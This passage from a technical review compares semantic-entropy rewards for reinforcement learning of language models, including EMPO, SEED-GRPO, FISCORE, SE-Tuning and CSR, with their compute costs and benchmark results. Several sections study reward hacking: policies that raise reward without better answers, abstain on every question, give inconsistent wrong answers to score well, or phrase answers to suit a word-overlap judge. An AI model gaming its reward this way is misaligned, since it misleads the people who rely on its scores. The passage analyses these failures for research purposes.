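For free-form questions, EMPO uses General-Verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to compare answers. Its prompt contains the question, one rollout's final answer labelled as the ground truth, and another's labelled as the student's answer. The code then checks whether "Yes" or "No" is the more probable next token. Each comparison takes one forward pass and generates no text. The code printed in the paper runs this test in only one direction, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as two-way,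 like the standard entailment test.

The clustering is greedy, as in the original method, so a group of 12 rollouts takes 11 comparisons if they all fall into one cluster and 66 if each forms its own. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, count the extra model as a drawback of EMPO, since their own reward uses only the policy.

Zhang and colleagues first tried a DeBERTa model with 300 million parameters. (The survey by Wang and colleagues lists DeBERTa-v3-large as EMPO's judge for free-form questions.) The model clustered answers poorly, and reward hacking was frequent during training, meaning that the policy earned more reward without giving better answers. DeBERTa had done well on the short answers that Kuhn and colleagues tested, but the answers here included matrices and code as well as sentences. Training also makes a judge's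 errors more harmful. If the judge wrongly merges some kinds of answers, those answers form larger clusters and earn more reward, so the policy learns to produce more of them.

### Measured training time

Zhang and colleagues compared the total running time of EMPO with that of GRPO on a machine with eight A100 GPUs:

| Policy and task | Judge in EMPO | GRPO hours | EMPO hours | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
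| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | Rules | 11.2 | 11.7 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Rules | 8.5 | 8.7 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, free-form | 1.5B model | 9.5 | 11.1 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, free-form | 1.5B model | 12.4 | 14.6 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, free-form | 1.5B model | 11.0 | 11.5 | 5% |

The mathematics runs used 7 rollouts per question and the free-form runs used 12. Larger models did not always take longer, partly because the settings differed. For example, the 14B model was limited to 768 tokens per answer, while the 3B and 7B models were limited to 1,024.

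The time spent on judging depends on the number of pairs compared, not on the size of the policy, so the drop from 2.2 extra hours for the 7B model to 0.5 for the 14B model is surprising. The 14B model's answers may have agreed with each other more often, or running times may just vary. Peak memory suggests some such variation, since it was higher with EMPO in three of the five comparisons and lower in the other two. The printed code judges one pair at a time, so batching the pairs would probably reduce the overhead.

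SEED-GRPO only compares extracted answers, so its overhead should be close to EMPO's on mathematics. Generating rollouts takes the most compute. Chen and colleagues used 128 questions per step, with 8 or 16 rollouts per question and up to 3,000 tokens per rollout.

### Results for EMPO

For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions from NuminaMath-CoT and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks. For free-form reasoning, they trained on 18,000 questions from several subjects and tested on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many fields. EMPO used only the questions, without the correct answers that the GRPO baseline used.

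| Policy and test | Before training | Before training, five examples in the prompt | GRPO | EMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 28.1% | – | 42.0% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 30.7% | – | 46.8% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU-Pro | 6.8% | 35.3% | 35.2% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 32.1% | 46.8% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 32.7% | 51.4% | 59.6% | 58.8% |

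The version of the paper at the NeurIPS 2025 conference gives a larger gain for the 7B mathematics model, from 33.7% to 51.6%.

On mathematics, EMPO did about as well as GRPO trained with an answer key. Its 1.3-point lead with the 7B model comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems on which it solved three more than GRPO. GRPO was slightly ahead on average over the other four benchmarks.

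EMPO's gains on MMLU-Pro are less impressive when compared with prompting. Five worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained 7B model from 32.1% to 46.8%, which is most of EMPO's improvement. For the 3B model, the examples alone did better than EMPO. The 3B model's initial score of 6.8% is so low that the model probably often failed to give its answer in the requested form, and rewarding agreement between rollouts is an easy way to teach a consistent form. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the 7B model reached 28.8% with EMPO and 33.8% with GRPO.

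EMPO also needs a policy whose answers are fairly consistent initially. Training did not converge from Llama 3 base models because their answers varied too much. Starting from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, EMPO raised the average mathematics score from 20.8% to 26.3%, compared with 27.0% for GRPO.

Zhang and colleagues also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. EMPO and GRPO both improved it for small *k*, but with tens or hundreds of samples the untrained model caught up and sometimes did better. The researchers conclude that training mostly makes the model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce.

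### Results for SEED-GRPO

Chen and colleagues trained on 8,500 problems from the MATH dataset and also averaged scores over five mathematics benchmarks, though not exactly the same ones. In their main comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.2% before training, 51.4% with Dr.GRPO and 56.6% with SEED-GRPO. With 16 rollouts instead of 8, SEED-GRPO reached 58.2%. Its advantage over Dr.GRPO was smaller on the 1.5B model, at 43.5% against 42.1%.

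Much of the 7B difference may come from longer training. The 56.6% model trained for 928 steps and the Dr.GRPO baseline for 400. The 16-rollout model trained for only 360 steps, but it used 1.8 times as many rollouts in total as the baseline. The closest match is a SEED-GRPO run with 384 steps and 8 rollouts:

| Method (7B) | Steps | Rollouts per question | Total rollouts | AIME 2024 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
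| Dr.GRPO | 400 | 8 | 410,000 | 43.3% | 80.0% |
| SEED-GRPO | 384 | 8 | 393,000 | 40.0% | 81.4% |
| SEED-GRPO | 928 | 8 | 950,000 | 46.7% | 83.0% |
| SEED-GRPO | 360 | 16 | 737,000 | 56.7% | 83.4% |

In the matched run, SEED-GRPO solved one fewer of the 30 AIME problems and scored 1.4 points higher on MATH. This is little evidence that the entropy scaling helped.

The 56.6% is also the best result. Three runs with the same settings averaged 54.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, although the benchmark means printed beside the 54.7% average 54.1%. Setting α to 0.01 gave 52.7% and setting it to 0.03 gave 54.6%, differences not much larger than the variation between runs. If the scaling factor never falls below 0.98, as the stated entropy range implies, it is hard to see how it could produce a five-point gain.

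SEED-GRPO's highest average, 64.0%, came from a different starting model, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The baseline row for this model is unusable because four of its six numbers are identical to those for Dr.GRPO on the other model.

### When the majority is wrong

EMPO reinforces the most common answer whether or not it is correct. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In a group of seven rollouts, the wrong answer has the majority 71% of the time, so most updates make it more likely, and it then wins the majority even more often. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle in training that rewards the majority-vote answer.

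He and colleagues prove that majority-vote training converges to a policy that always gives the initial majority answer, if the majority never changes and every update makes it more likely. If each round fully optimized the reward with a KL penalty of weight β, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With β = 1, the probability of that answer would rise from 0.40 to 0.64 after one round and 0.83 after two. Actual training takes smaller steps in the same direction.

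They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority-vote rewards. At first the model did as well as one trained with correct answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and training collapsed after around 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. Training stayed stable for 600 steps on sets of 128 problems or fewer, but not on sets of 512 or more.

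One test used 32 problems where almost all the initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps the majority answer was wrong on every problem, but accuracy on two separate benchmarks still improved. Reinforcing a wrong answer therefore doesn't necessarily make the model less accurate on other questions.

These experiments did not include EMPO, but He and colleagues extend their theory to similar rewards, and EMPO's training sets are well within the size range where majority voting collapsed. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy rose steadily during their mathematics run, which could mean that EMPO is more stable or that they stopped training before it collapsed.

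EMPO's main safeguard is its pair of entropy thresholds. They can't identify a wrong majority, since the example group with clusters of 5, 2 and 1 has a moderate entropy whichever answer is correct. But the lower threshold can stop training on a question once the rollouts mostly agree, which limits how far EMPO pushes any one answer. EMPO also removed overly difficult free-form questions before training, which probably reduced the number of wrong majorities.

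Later methods for majority-vote training try to detect bad majorities more directly. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes SCRL, which filters out uncertain majority answers, and TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* checks answers with an external tool, which can overturn a popular wrong answer. The tool provides evidence from outside the policy, but it has to run during training.

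## Uncertainty scored during training in FISCORE, or once beforehand

EMPO and SEED-GRPO recompute semantic entropy each time a question comes up in training. Another option is to score each question once before training and reuse the scores. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) introduced FISCORE, which recomputes its scores during training, and compared it with a baseline whose scores stay fixed.

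### A confidence reward for each rollout

In FISCORE, the policy writes a short answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as abstaining. GRPO samples ten rollouts per question, and a DeBERTa entailment model groups their answers into semantic clusters. The confidence reward is 1 for "sure" if the rollout's cluster holds at least five answers, 1 for "unsure" if it holds fewer, and 0 otherwise.

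The policy also earns 4 points for matching the answer key and up to 2 for using the right format. Leaving out the format points, which are the same for all well-formed rollouts, the rewards are:

| Answer | "Sure" | "Unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, cluster of 5 or more | 5 | 4 |
| Correct, smaller cluster | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong, cluster of 5 or more | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, smaller cluster | 0 | 1 |

The better label depends only on agreement, so a policy that usually gives the same wrong answer earns more reward by calling it "sure". "Sure" becomes the better label when the policy gives an answer about 40% of the time, rather than 50%, because each rollout counts towards its own cluster. At a probability of 0.4, a rollout with that answer needs at least four matches among the other nine, which happens 52% of the time.

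Clustering ten answers takes at most 90 entailment checks, two for each of the 45 pairs, but 18 are enough if all ten agree. An and Xu describe comparing a new answer with any member of a cluster, not just the first, which adds comparisons when there are several large clusters. Under the earlier budget's assumptions, 90 checks take nearly four times as many operations as generating ten 16-token rollouts from an 8-billion-parameter policy, and 18 checks take about three-quarters as many.

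FISCORE also slows generation after training, because the model writes a full answer even when it abstains. An and Xu found that generation took roughly three to four times as long as with short direct answers.

FISCORE computes its reward during training, but it also needs uncertainty scores beforehand. An and Xu removed questions with a semantic entropy below 1, because GRPO learns little from groups of answers that mostly agree, and training on them would make the policy abstain too rarely. If seven of ten answers agree, the discrete entropy is at most 0.94, so with ten samples the filter would leave only questions where the initial policy's largest cluster held six answers or fewer.

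### Group size and the accuracy reward

An and Xu varied the group size using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy and testing on TriviaQA. Larger groups improved results up to about ten rollouts, and the gains beyond that were negligible. Going from ten rollouts to twenty would raise the maximum number of checks from 90 to 380. A larger group makes both the cluster sizes and GRPO's group average more precise, so either or both could explain the improvement.

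FISCORE includes the accuracy reward to stop the policy from settling on a single wrong answer. When the reward was removed, the policy instead abstained on almost every question. Ten different answers labelled "unsure" earn the full confidence reward, and so do ten identical answers labelled "sure". The entropy filter probably pushed the policy towards "unsure", since it kept questions where the answers already varied and "unsure" often earned the reward from the start. Raising the weight of the accuracy reward steadily improved the results.

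An answer key does not always prevent this collapse. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, most groups that mixed abstentions with answers contained only wrong answers, and abstaining always has a positive advantage in such groups. With the smallest batch size, the policy soon abstained on every question, and learning stopped because all rewards were equal.

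### SE-Tuning and GRPO-SE

Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, score each question once. Their method, often called SE-Tuning, works as follows:

1. Sample one answer at temperature 0.1 and ten at temperature 1.
2. Compute the discrete semantic entropy of the ten.
3. If the entropy is above a threshold, make "I don't know the answer" the training target. Otherwise, use the low-temperature answer.
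4. Fine-tune the model to reproduce these targets, without reinforcement learning.

The targets can be made without labelled answers, but choosing the threshold requires them. Tjandra and colleagues trained a model at each of nine thresholds and kept the one that did best on labelled validation questions. All nine runs could use the same uncertainty scores.

They measured results by the distance from a perfect model,

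$$\mathrm{AED} = \sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (1-C)^2}{2}},$$

where *I* and *C* are the shares of all questions that the model answers incorrectly and correctly. A model that answers everything has an AED equal to its error rate, and one that always abstains has 0.71. The averages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with two different entailment judges, were:

| Answers and test questions | Untrained model | DeBERTa as judge | Llama-3-70B as judge |
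|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, same dataset as training | 0.380 | 0.411 | 0.364 |
| Sentences, other datasets | 0.425 | 0.432 | 0.406 |
| Short answers, same dataset as training | 0.467 | 0.427 | 0.428 |
| Short answers, other datasets | 0.525 | 0.482 | 0.473 |

On full sentences, training with DeBERTa's scores made the model worse than no training, while the larger judge's scores improved it. A 70-billion-parameter judge takes about 78 times as many operations per token as the 900-million-parameter DeBERTa. That much computation is far more practical for one pass over 2,000 questions, the size of each training set, than at every step of a long run.

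An and Xu's baseline, GRPO-SE, trains with GRPO on the data that SE-Tuning produces. The policy writes "sure" or "unsure" as in FISCORE, but the reward comes from the entropy of the whole question, computed before training. An and Xu describe this reward only in general terms, without a formula.

### Embedding entropy as a fixed target

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, also compute scores before training, but they use embeddings instead of entailment checks. They sample several answers per question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, embed each one and build a matrix of the similarities between them. After scaling the matrix so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, they compute the von Neumann entropy:

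$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i.$$

For two answers with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. Their entropy is 0 for identical answers, 0.20 for a similarity of 0.9, and 0.69 for unrelated answers. The entropy therefore reflects partial agreement without requiring a decision about which answers are equivalent.

Jenane and colleagues convert this entropy into a probability with Platt scaling. This fits the two constants in $u_{\mathrm{cal}} = \sigma(AH+B)$, where σ is the logistic function, to held-out questions with known answers. The result estimates the chance that the model's answer is wrong. GRPO then trains the model to report this number. The model sees the question and an answer generated earlier, reflects in a sentence or two and states an uncertainty *u*. The reward is

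$$R = 1 - \max(0.05,\ |u-u_{\mathrm{cal}}|),$$

so any estimate within 0.05 of the target earns the maximum of 0.95.

They compared this with a squared-error reward like that of Damani and colleagues:

| Method | ECE, trivia and Google queries | AUROC | ECE, GSM8K mathematics | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with written reasoning | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Squared error against correctness | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
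| Precomputed entropy | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The precomputed target greatly improved calibration but did not improve ranking. On GSM8K, which was not in the training data, the stated uncertainties closely matched the error rate on average but only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones. Training took 10 to 14 hours on one H200 GPU, depending on the method.

### Entropy used to order the training data

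Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, also fix their semantic entropy scores before training, but don't use them as a reward. They sample eight solutions to each mathematics problem from the initial policy and cluster them by final answer. They then train on the low-entropy half of the problems before the high-entropy half.

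The printed formula weights each cluster by the probabilities of its full texts. For long solutions, this would usually put almost all the weight on one cluster and give an entropy near zero. The reported values are mostly between 1.0 and 1.75, so the code probably doesn't follow the formula as printed.

The ordering seems to help little. With the other changes to GRPO in place, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 43.3% over six benchmarks without the ordering, 43.8% with two stages and 42.3% with three. Adding the ordering to plain GRPO raised the average from 35.4% to 42.1%, but plain GRPO was a weak baseline because it scored below the untrained model's 37.9%.

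### When scoring once is cheaper

An and Xu trained for one pass over the data, so FISCORE's reward clusters the rollouts for each question only once. Scoring the same 15,000 questions beforehand would take about as many entailment checks, plus 150,000 extra answers, because GRPO would still have to generate its own rollouts during training.

Let *g* be the cost of sampling ten answers and *c* the cost of clustering them. Over *E* passes, scoring during training adds *Ec* and scoring beforehand adds *g* + *c*. Scoring beforehand is cheaper only if

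$$E > 1 + \frac{g}{c}.$$

With 16-token answers and all 90 checks, *g*/*c* is about 0.26, so scoring beforehand takes less compute from the second pass on. With 1,000-token answers and a judge that reads only the final answers, *g*/*c* is about 16.5, and scoring beforehand takes less compute only from the 18th pass on. Repeated runs that reuse the same scores count as extra passes, so SE-Tuning's search over nine thresholds benefits from scoring beforehand. FISCORE scores uncertainty both before and during training, because its entropy filter needs scores before training starts.

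In Jenane and colleagues' method, the GRPO rollouts are uncertainty reports about a fixed answer, so they can't be used to measure how much the answers vary. Updating the scores during training would require sampling new answers.

### FISCORE compared with GRPO-SE

An and Xu trained on Pararel, a set of short factual questions, and tested on three other datasets as well. Their reliability score is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores. One measures how well the trained model still answers the questions that the initial model got right, and the other how well it abstains on those the initial model got wrong. The results, averaged over three runs, were:

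| Policy and test dataset | SE-Tuning | GRPO-SE | FISCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, Pararel (training dataset) | 76.6 | 73.9 | 74.3 |
| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 47.7 | 65.0 | 70.8 |
| Llama3-8B, Natural Questions | 40.0 | 49.5 | 61.3 |
| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 31.0 | 57.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Pararel (training dataset) | 76.5 | 79.0 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 45.4 | 72.0 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 47.2 | 55.3 | 66.8 |
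| Qwen2.5-7B, SciQ | 54.0 | 61.0 | 64.6 |

FISCORE beat GRPO-SE on all three unfamiliar datasets with both models. On Pararel, it was about even with GRPO-SE for Llama and 2.4 points behind for Qwen. It abstained less accurately there but answered 51.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 31.7% for GRPO-SE and 44.1% for the initial model. Untrained Qwen, prompted with six examples to indicate whether it was sure, scored 80.2 on Pararel, higher than either method, but only 59.9 on TriviaQA.

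An and Xu attribute FISCORE's advantage to scoring each rollout separately. The comparison can't confirm this or isolate the effect of timing, because the methods differ in several ways. FISCORE updates its scores during training, scores individual answers instead of whole questions, and gives a large reward for matching the answer key. The training questions probably differed too, since FISCORE drops low-entropy questions, while SE-Tuning needs them as examples of when to answer. Recomputing GRPO-SE's entropy from the current rollouts, with everything else unchanged, would test timing alone, and the only extra computation would be the entailment checks.

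The choice of training algorithm may matter more than when uncertainty is scored. SE-Tuning and GRPO-SE use the same fixed scores, but on the three unfamiliar datasets GRPO-SE averages 17.6 points higher for Llama and 13.9 for Qwen. FISCORE averages a further 7.6 points above GRPO-SE for Llama and 8.1 for Qwen. Even the comparison between SE-Tuning and GRPO-SE doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect, because SE-Tuning's models say "I don't know" instead of labelling an answer.

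### How fixed scores go stale

An uncertainty score computed once beforehand describes the policy as it was before training. FISCORE raised Llama's accuracy on Pararel from 48.8% to 59.4%, so the policy learned to answer some questions it initially got wrong. A label fixed at the start would keep training the policy to abstain on them.

*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured this kind of drift in success rates. The method keeps questions that the current policy solves between 20% and 80% of the time. The policy in training failed about half the time throughout, but its initial version failed more and more often on the selected questions. Filtering with fixed difficulty scores improved only marginally on plain GRPO, but those scores came from a different model and may have fitted the policy poorly from the start.

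Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *TruthRL*. They sampled 256 answers per question before training and marked a question as unknown if none was correct. On unknown questions, abstaining earned 1 and any other response −1. Adding this rule to a reward that otherwise gave 1 for correct answers, 0 for abstaining and −1 for errors lowered average truthfulness, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the policy changed during training.

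GRPO's arithmetic supports this explanation. If a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, the labels have no effect, because GRPO normalizes any two reward values to the same advantages. The labels change the update only when a rollout correctly answers a question marked unknown, and then they penalize the correct answer. Unless the drop was variation between runs, it must have come from labels that were outdated or wrong from the start. The same labels raised truthfulness from 4.5 to 11.7 when the original reward treated abstentions and errors alike.

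Updating the labels is not enough to prevent excessive abstention. Gao and colleagues treat a question as answerable if any rollout in the current group is correct. They reward abstention only if no rollout is correct and otherwise penalize it as much as an error. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B trained this way answered 36.0% of questions correctly and abstained on 50.0%, compared with 34.9% and 53.6% for the fixed reward of 1, 0 and −1. In groups without a correct answer, the two rewards again produce identical advantages. Accuracy rose to 42.7% only when a first training stage used a reward for correctness alone on half the data.

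A current label is also noisier than one based on many samples. If a policy answers a question correctly 5% of the time, a group of ten rollouts contains no correct answer 60% of the time, while 256 samples would almost always contain at least one. *REIN* (2026), which uses the same kind of group estimate, notes that larger groups make the estimate less uncertain but take more compute to generate and check.

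Besides saving compute, fixed scores have the advantage that the policy can't change them. When FISCORE had no accuracy reward, the policy could earn the full confidence reward by giving inconsistent answers and calling them all "unsure". Making its answers inconsistent would gain nothing if the score were computed beforehand. Training can also make answers agree without making them correct, and then the initial entropy may predict errors better than the current entropy.

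Jenane and colleagues keep the answering model fixed, so the precomputed entropy still describes it. They train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and switch it on only after the original model has answered. This training therefore can't improve the answers.

If the answers do have to improve, a trainer making several passes could cluster each question's rollouts after the update and use the resulting scores on the next pass. The scores would be one pass old, but the entailment checks would no longer delay training. The policy could still influence its later scores, so an accuracy reward would probably still be needed.

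## Word overlap in place of a language-model judge in CSR

EMPO rewards rollouts for agreeing with each other whether or not they are right. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-Level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), which uses an answer key to decide whether to reward agreement. A correct rollout gets a higher reward when the rest of its group gives the same answer, and an incorrect one gets a higher reward when the others give different answers. The aim is to train a policy whose semantic entropy is low when it is right and high when it is wrong.

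CSR uses a language model to compare every pair of rollouts throughout training. Yu and colleagues also tested a judge that needs much less compute, which treats two answers as equivalent if they share enough words.

### The calibration reward

For rollout *j*, let $Q_j$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and let $\hat p_j$ be the share of the other rollouts in the group that match it in meaning. The normalized calibration reward is

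$$r^{\mathrm{cal}}_j = Q_j\,\hat p_j + (1-Q_j)(1-\hat p_j).$$

A correct rollout's reward is therefore the fraction of the other rollouts that agree with it, and an incorrect rollout's reward is the fraction that disagree. Yu and colleagues start from the cross-entropy between agreement and correctness. Both are either 0 or 1, so the cross-entropy of a pair has only two possible values, which a small constant keeps finite. Rescaling those values to 0 and 1 gives the formula above.

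The full reward is $Q_j + \lambda\, r^{\mathrm{cal}}_j$, where the weight λ rises steadily from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. GRPO then normalizes this reward within the group as usual. CSR uses the rollouts that GRPO already samples, so it generates no extra text in training.

Take the earlier group of eight rollouts in clusters of 5, 2 and 1. Each rollout has seven others to compare with, so $\hat p$ is 4/7 in the largest cluster, 1/7 in the pair and 0 for the single answer. With λ = 1, the results are:

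| Correct answer | Rollouts | Calibration reward | Full reward | Advantage | Advantage from the calibration reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of 5 | 5 correct | 0.57 | 1.57 | +0.77 | −0.75 |
| | 2 wrong | 0.86 | 0.86 | −1.43 | +0.96 |
| | 1 wrong | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.99 | +1.82 |
| Cluster of 2 | 5 wrong | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.77 | 0.00 |
| | 2 correct | 0.14 | 1.14 | +1.43 | −1.15 |
| | 1 wrong | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.99 | +2.31 |

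EMPO gives the majority answer an advantage of +0.76 whether that answer is right or wrong. CSR gives it almost the same advantage when it is right, but makes it less likely when it is wrong. In that case, CSR also reinforces the wrong answer that appears only once, because that answer is rare.

### Why it needs a correctness term

Without the correctness term, the correct rollouts have the lowest advantage in both cases, as the last column shows. Yu and colleagues give the example of one correct rollout among seven wrong ones that all differ. The correct rollout gets 0 and each wrong one gets 1.

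The problem is more general than their example. Suppose a question has one right answer and the judge makes no mistakes. In a group of *K* rollouts, if *c* are correct and a wrong answer occurs *w* times, each correct rollout earns (*c* − 1)/(*K* − 1) and each rollout with that wrong answer earns (*K* − *w*)/(*K* − 1). Since *c* + *w* can't exceed *K*, the wrong rollouts always earn more, so the calibration reward alone pushes the policy towards wrong answers in every group that contains both correct and wrong rollouts.

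When Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on this reward alone, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 0.03, but its AUROC became very high. A policy can get this result by giving inconsistent wrong answers to almost every question and consistent correct answers to the rest.

Adding 1 for correctness guarantees that correct rollouts rank highest as long as λ is below 1. Yu and colleagues start with λ below 1 because isolated correct rollouts are common early in training, but λ passes 1 halfway through training. At the final value of 1.2, if two of eight rollouts are correct, each gets a reward of 1.17, less than the 1.20 for a wrong answer that occurs once. This may be why the usual range of λ reduced accuracy on a larger model, Qwen3-14B, for which they used 0.5 to 0.7.

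CSR also discourages abstention. Eight rollouts of "I don't know" would count as eight matching wrong answers and earn no reward. Llama's refusals fell from 12.6% of HotpotQA rollouts before training to 0.1% afterwards. When the trained policy is uncertain, its answers vary between rollouts, which a user who sees only one answer can't detect.

### Results with the language-model judge

Yu and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B for one pass over 10,000 HotpotQA questions. They left out the supporting passages, so the models had to answer from memory. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. They tested on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets: HotpotQA, TriviaQA, NQ-Open (Google queries) and MSMARCO (web search questions, often with full-sentence answers). They sampled 16 answers per question and converted the semantic entropy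 to a confidence of $e^{-SE}$. The confidence is 0.79 if 15 of the 16 answers agree.

CSR raised the average AUROC over the four datasets from 0.747 to 0.834 for Llama, from 0.788 to 0.868 for Qwen and from 0.743 to 0.805 for Mistral. Training on correctness alone changed these averages by at most 0.02.

One question asked who said that one man's vulgarity is another's lyric, and the correct answer is Justice Harlan. Llama trained on correctness alone answered "George Carlin" in all 16 samples, which gave a confidence of 1.00. The version trained with CSR was also wrong every time, but its answers fell into 11 clusters, which gave a confidence of 0.11. CSR thus trains the policy to make fewer of the consistent errors that semantic entropy misses.

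On HotpotQA, CSR raised accuracy by 23% relative to the untrained models, while correctness training raised it by 32%. On the other three datasets, neither method changed average accuracy by much more than 1%.

The benefit was also much smaller when the questions came with supporting passages. In that setting, Qwen's average AUROC over three datasets was 0.789 with CSR and 0.780 with correctness alone. Yu and colleagues report no error bars because repeated runs would take too much compute, so a difference of this size could be due to chance.

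Damani and colleagues' method, which trains a policy to state its confidence, had a lower AUROC of 0.710 in the same test with passages. But it needs only one answer to produce a confidence score, while CSR needs 16 answers and compares every pair.

### What the judge costs

Eight rollouts form 28 pairs. Training also requires checking each rollout against the answer key, for a total of 36 judgments per question and up to 360,000 for the 10,000 questions. Evaluation uses 16 samples, which require 120 pairwise comparisons and 16 correctness checks, or 136 judgments per question. Testing one policy on all four datasets therefore takes up to 544,000 judgments, more than training it. A deployed model has no answer key, but computing its confidence still takes the 120 pairwise comparisons.

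Judging took 33.2% of the elapsed time in a timed Llama run. If all judgments take equally long, the pairwise ones took about 26% of the total, so they lengthened the run by about 35%. The total running times roughly fit this estimate. A CSR run took 9 to 32 GPU-hours, depending on the model, and a run with only the correctness reward took 7 to 21. The comparisons in EMPO lengthened training by at most 18%, but EMPO clusters greedily and uses a 1.5-billion-parameter judge.

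Some of the pairwise judgments look unnecessary. If a question has one right answer, any two correct rollouts match, and a correct rollout never matches a wrong one. Once the rollouts have been checked for correctness, only pairs of wrong rollouts still need a judgment. With two of eight rollouts correct, that is 15 of the 28 pairs, and greedy clustering would reduce the number further.

Training on fewer questions would also reduce the number of judgments. In Qwen's 10,000-question run, ECE on HotpotQA fell from about 0.29 after 1,000 questions to 0.13 after 4,000, then by only about 0.01 more over the remaining 6,000. Stopping at 4,000 would cut the maximum to 144,000 judgments. However, the learning rate and λ followed schedules set for the full run, so a shorter run might give different results.

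At evaluation, the number of pairs of samples grows from 28 with 8 samples to 120 with 16 and 496 with 32. Yu and colleagues tried all three sizes with Llama on HotpotQA. CSR had a clearly higher AUROC than the untrained model at every size, and the gap did not close as the number of samples grew. An evaluation with 8 samples would therefore still show CSR's advantage, with less than a quarter of the pairwise judgments needed for 16.

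### Token-level F1 as an equivalence test

Token-level F1 measures how many words two texts share. If *A* and *B* are the sets of words in two answers, after converting them to lowercase and removing punctuation, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}, \qquad R=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|B|}.$$

The F1 score is 1 if two answers use the same words and 0 if they share none. The substitute judge treats the answers as equivalent if their score is above a threshold. The score is the same whichever answer comes first, and calculating it requires no model and takes almost no time.

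It makes mistakes both ways. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, compared F1 with a language model's verdicts on 1,176 answers and list examples of each kind. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) has another, where "Poland" and "The early Polish state" are both right. The table combines some of these with answers from the CSR experiments:

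| First answer | Second answer | Equivalent in context | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | There are 9 seasons of the Smurfs | Yes | 0.25 |
| 9 | 9 seasons | Yes | 0.67 |
| Poland | The early Polish state | Yes | 0.00 |
| Trojans | the Trojan side | Yes | 0.00 |
| June 16, 1911 | June 16, 1909 | No | 0.67 |
| Fontenberry Memorial Park | Fontenot Memorial Park | No | 0.67 |

No threshold can sort these pairs correctly, because three of them have the same score but only one of those three is equivalent. When a one-word answer is compared with an *n*-word sentence that contains it, as in the first pair, the F1 is 2/(*n* + 1), so the score falls as the sentence gets longer, even if the meaning stays the same.

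During training, such mistakes can make the reward depend on wording. Suppose all eight rollouts correctly answer that the Smurfs ran for nine seasons, but five use the sentence in the table and three just say "9". A language-model judge would treat them all as equivalent, so every advantage would be zero. Under F1, each sentence matches four of the other seven rollouts, and each short answer matches two. After GRPO's normalization, the sentences get an advantage of +0.77 and the short answers −1.29, however small λ is. The policy would learn to phrase correct answers in the most common way.

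The incentive is reversed for wrong answers. A policy could get a higher reward by rephrasing a wrong answer than by repeating it word for word, even though its uncertainty would be the same.

### Replacing the judge in training and evaluation

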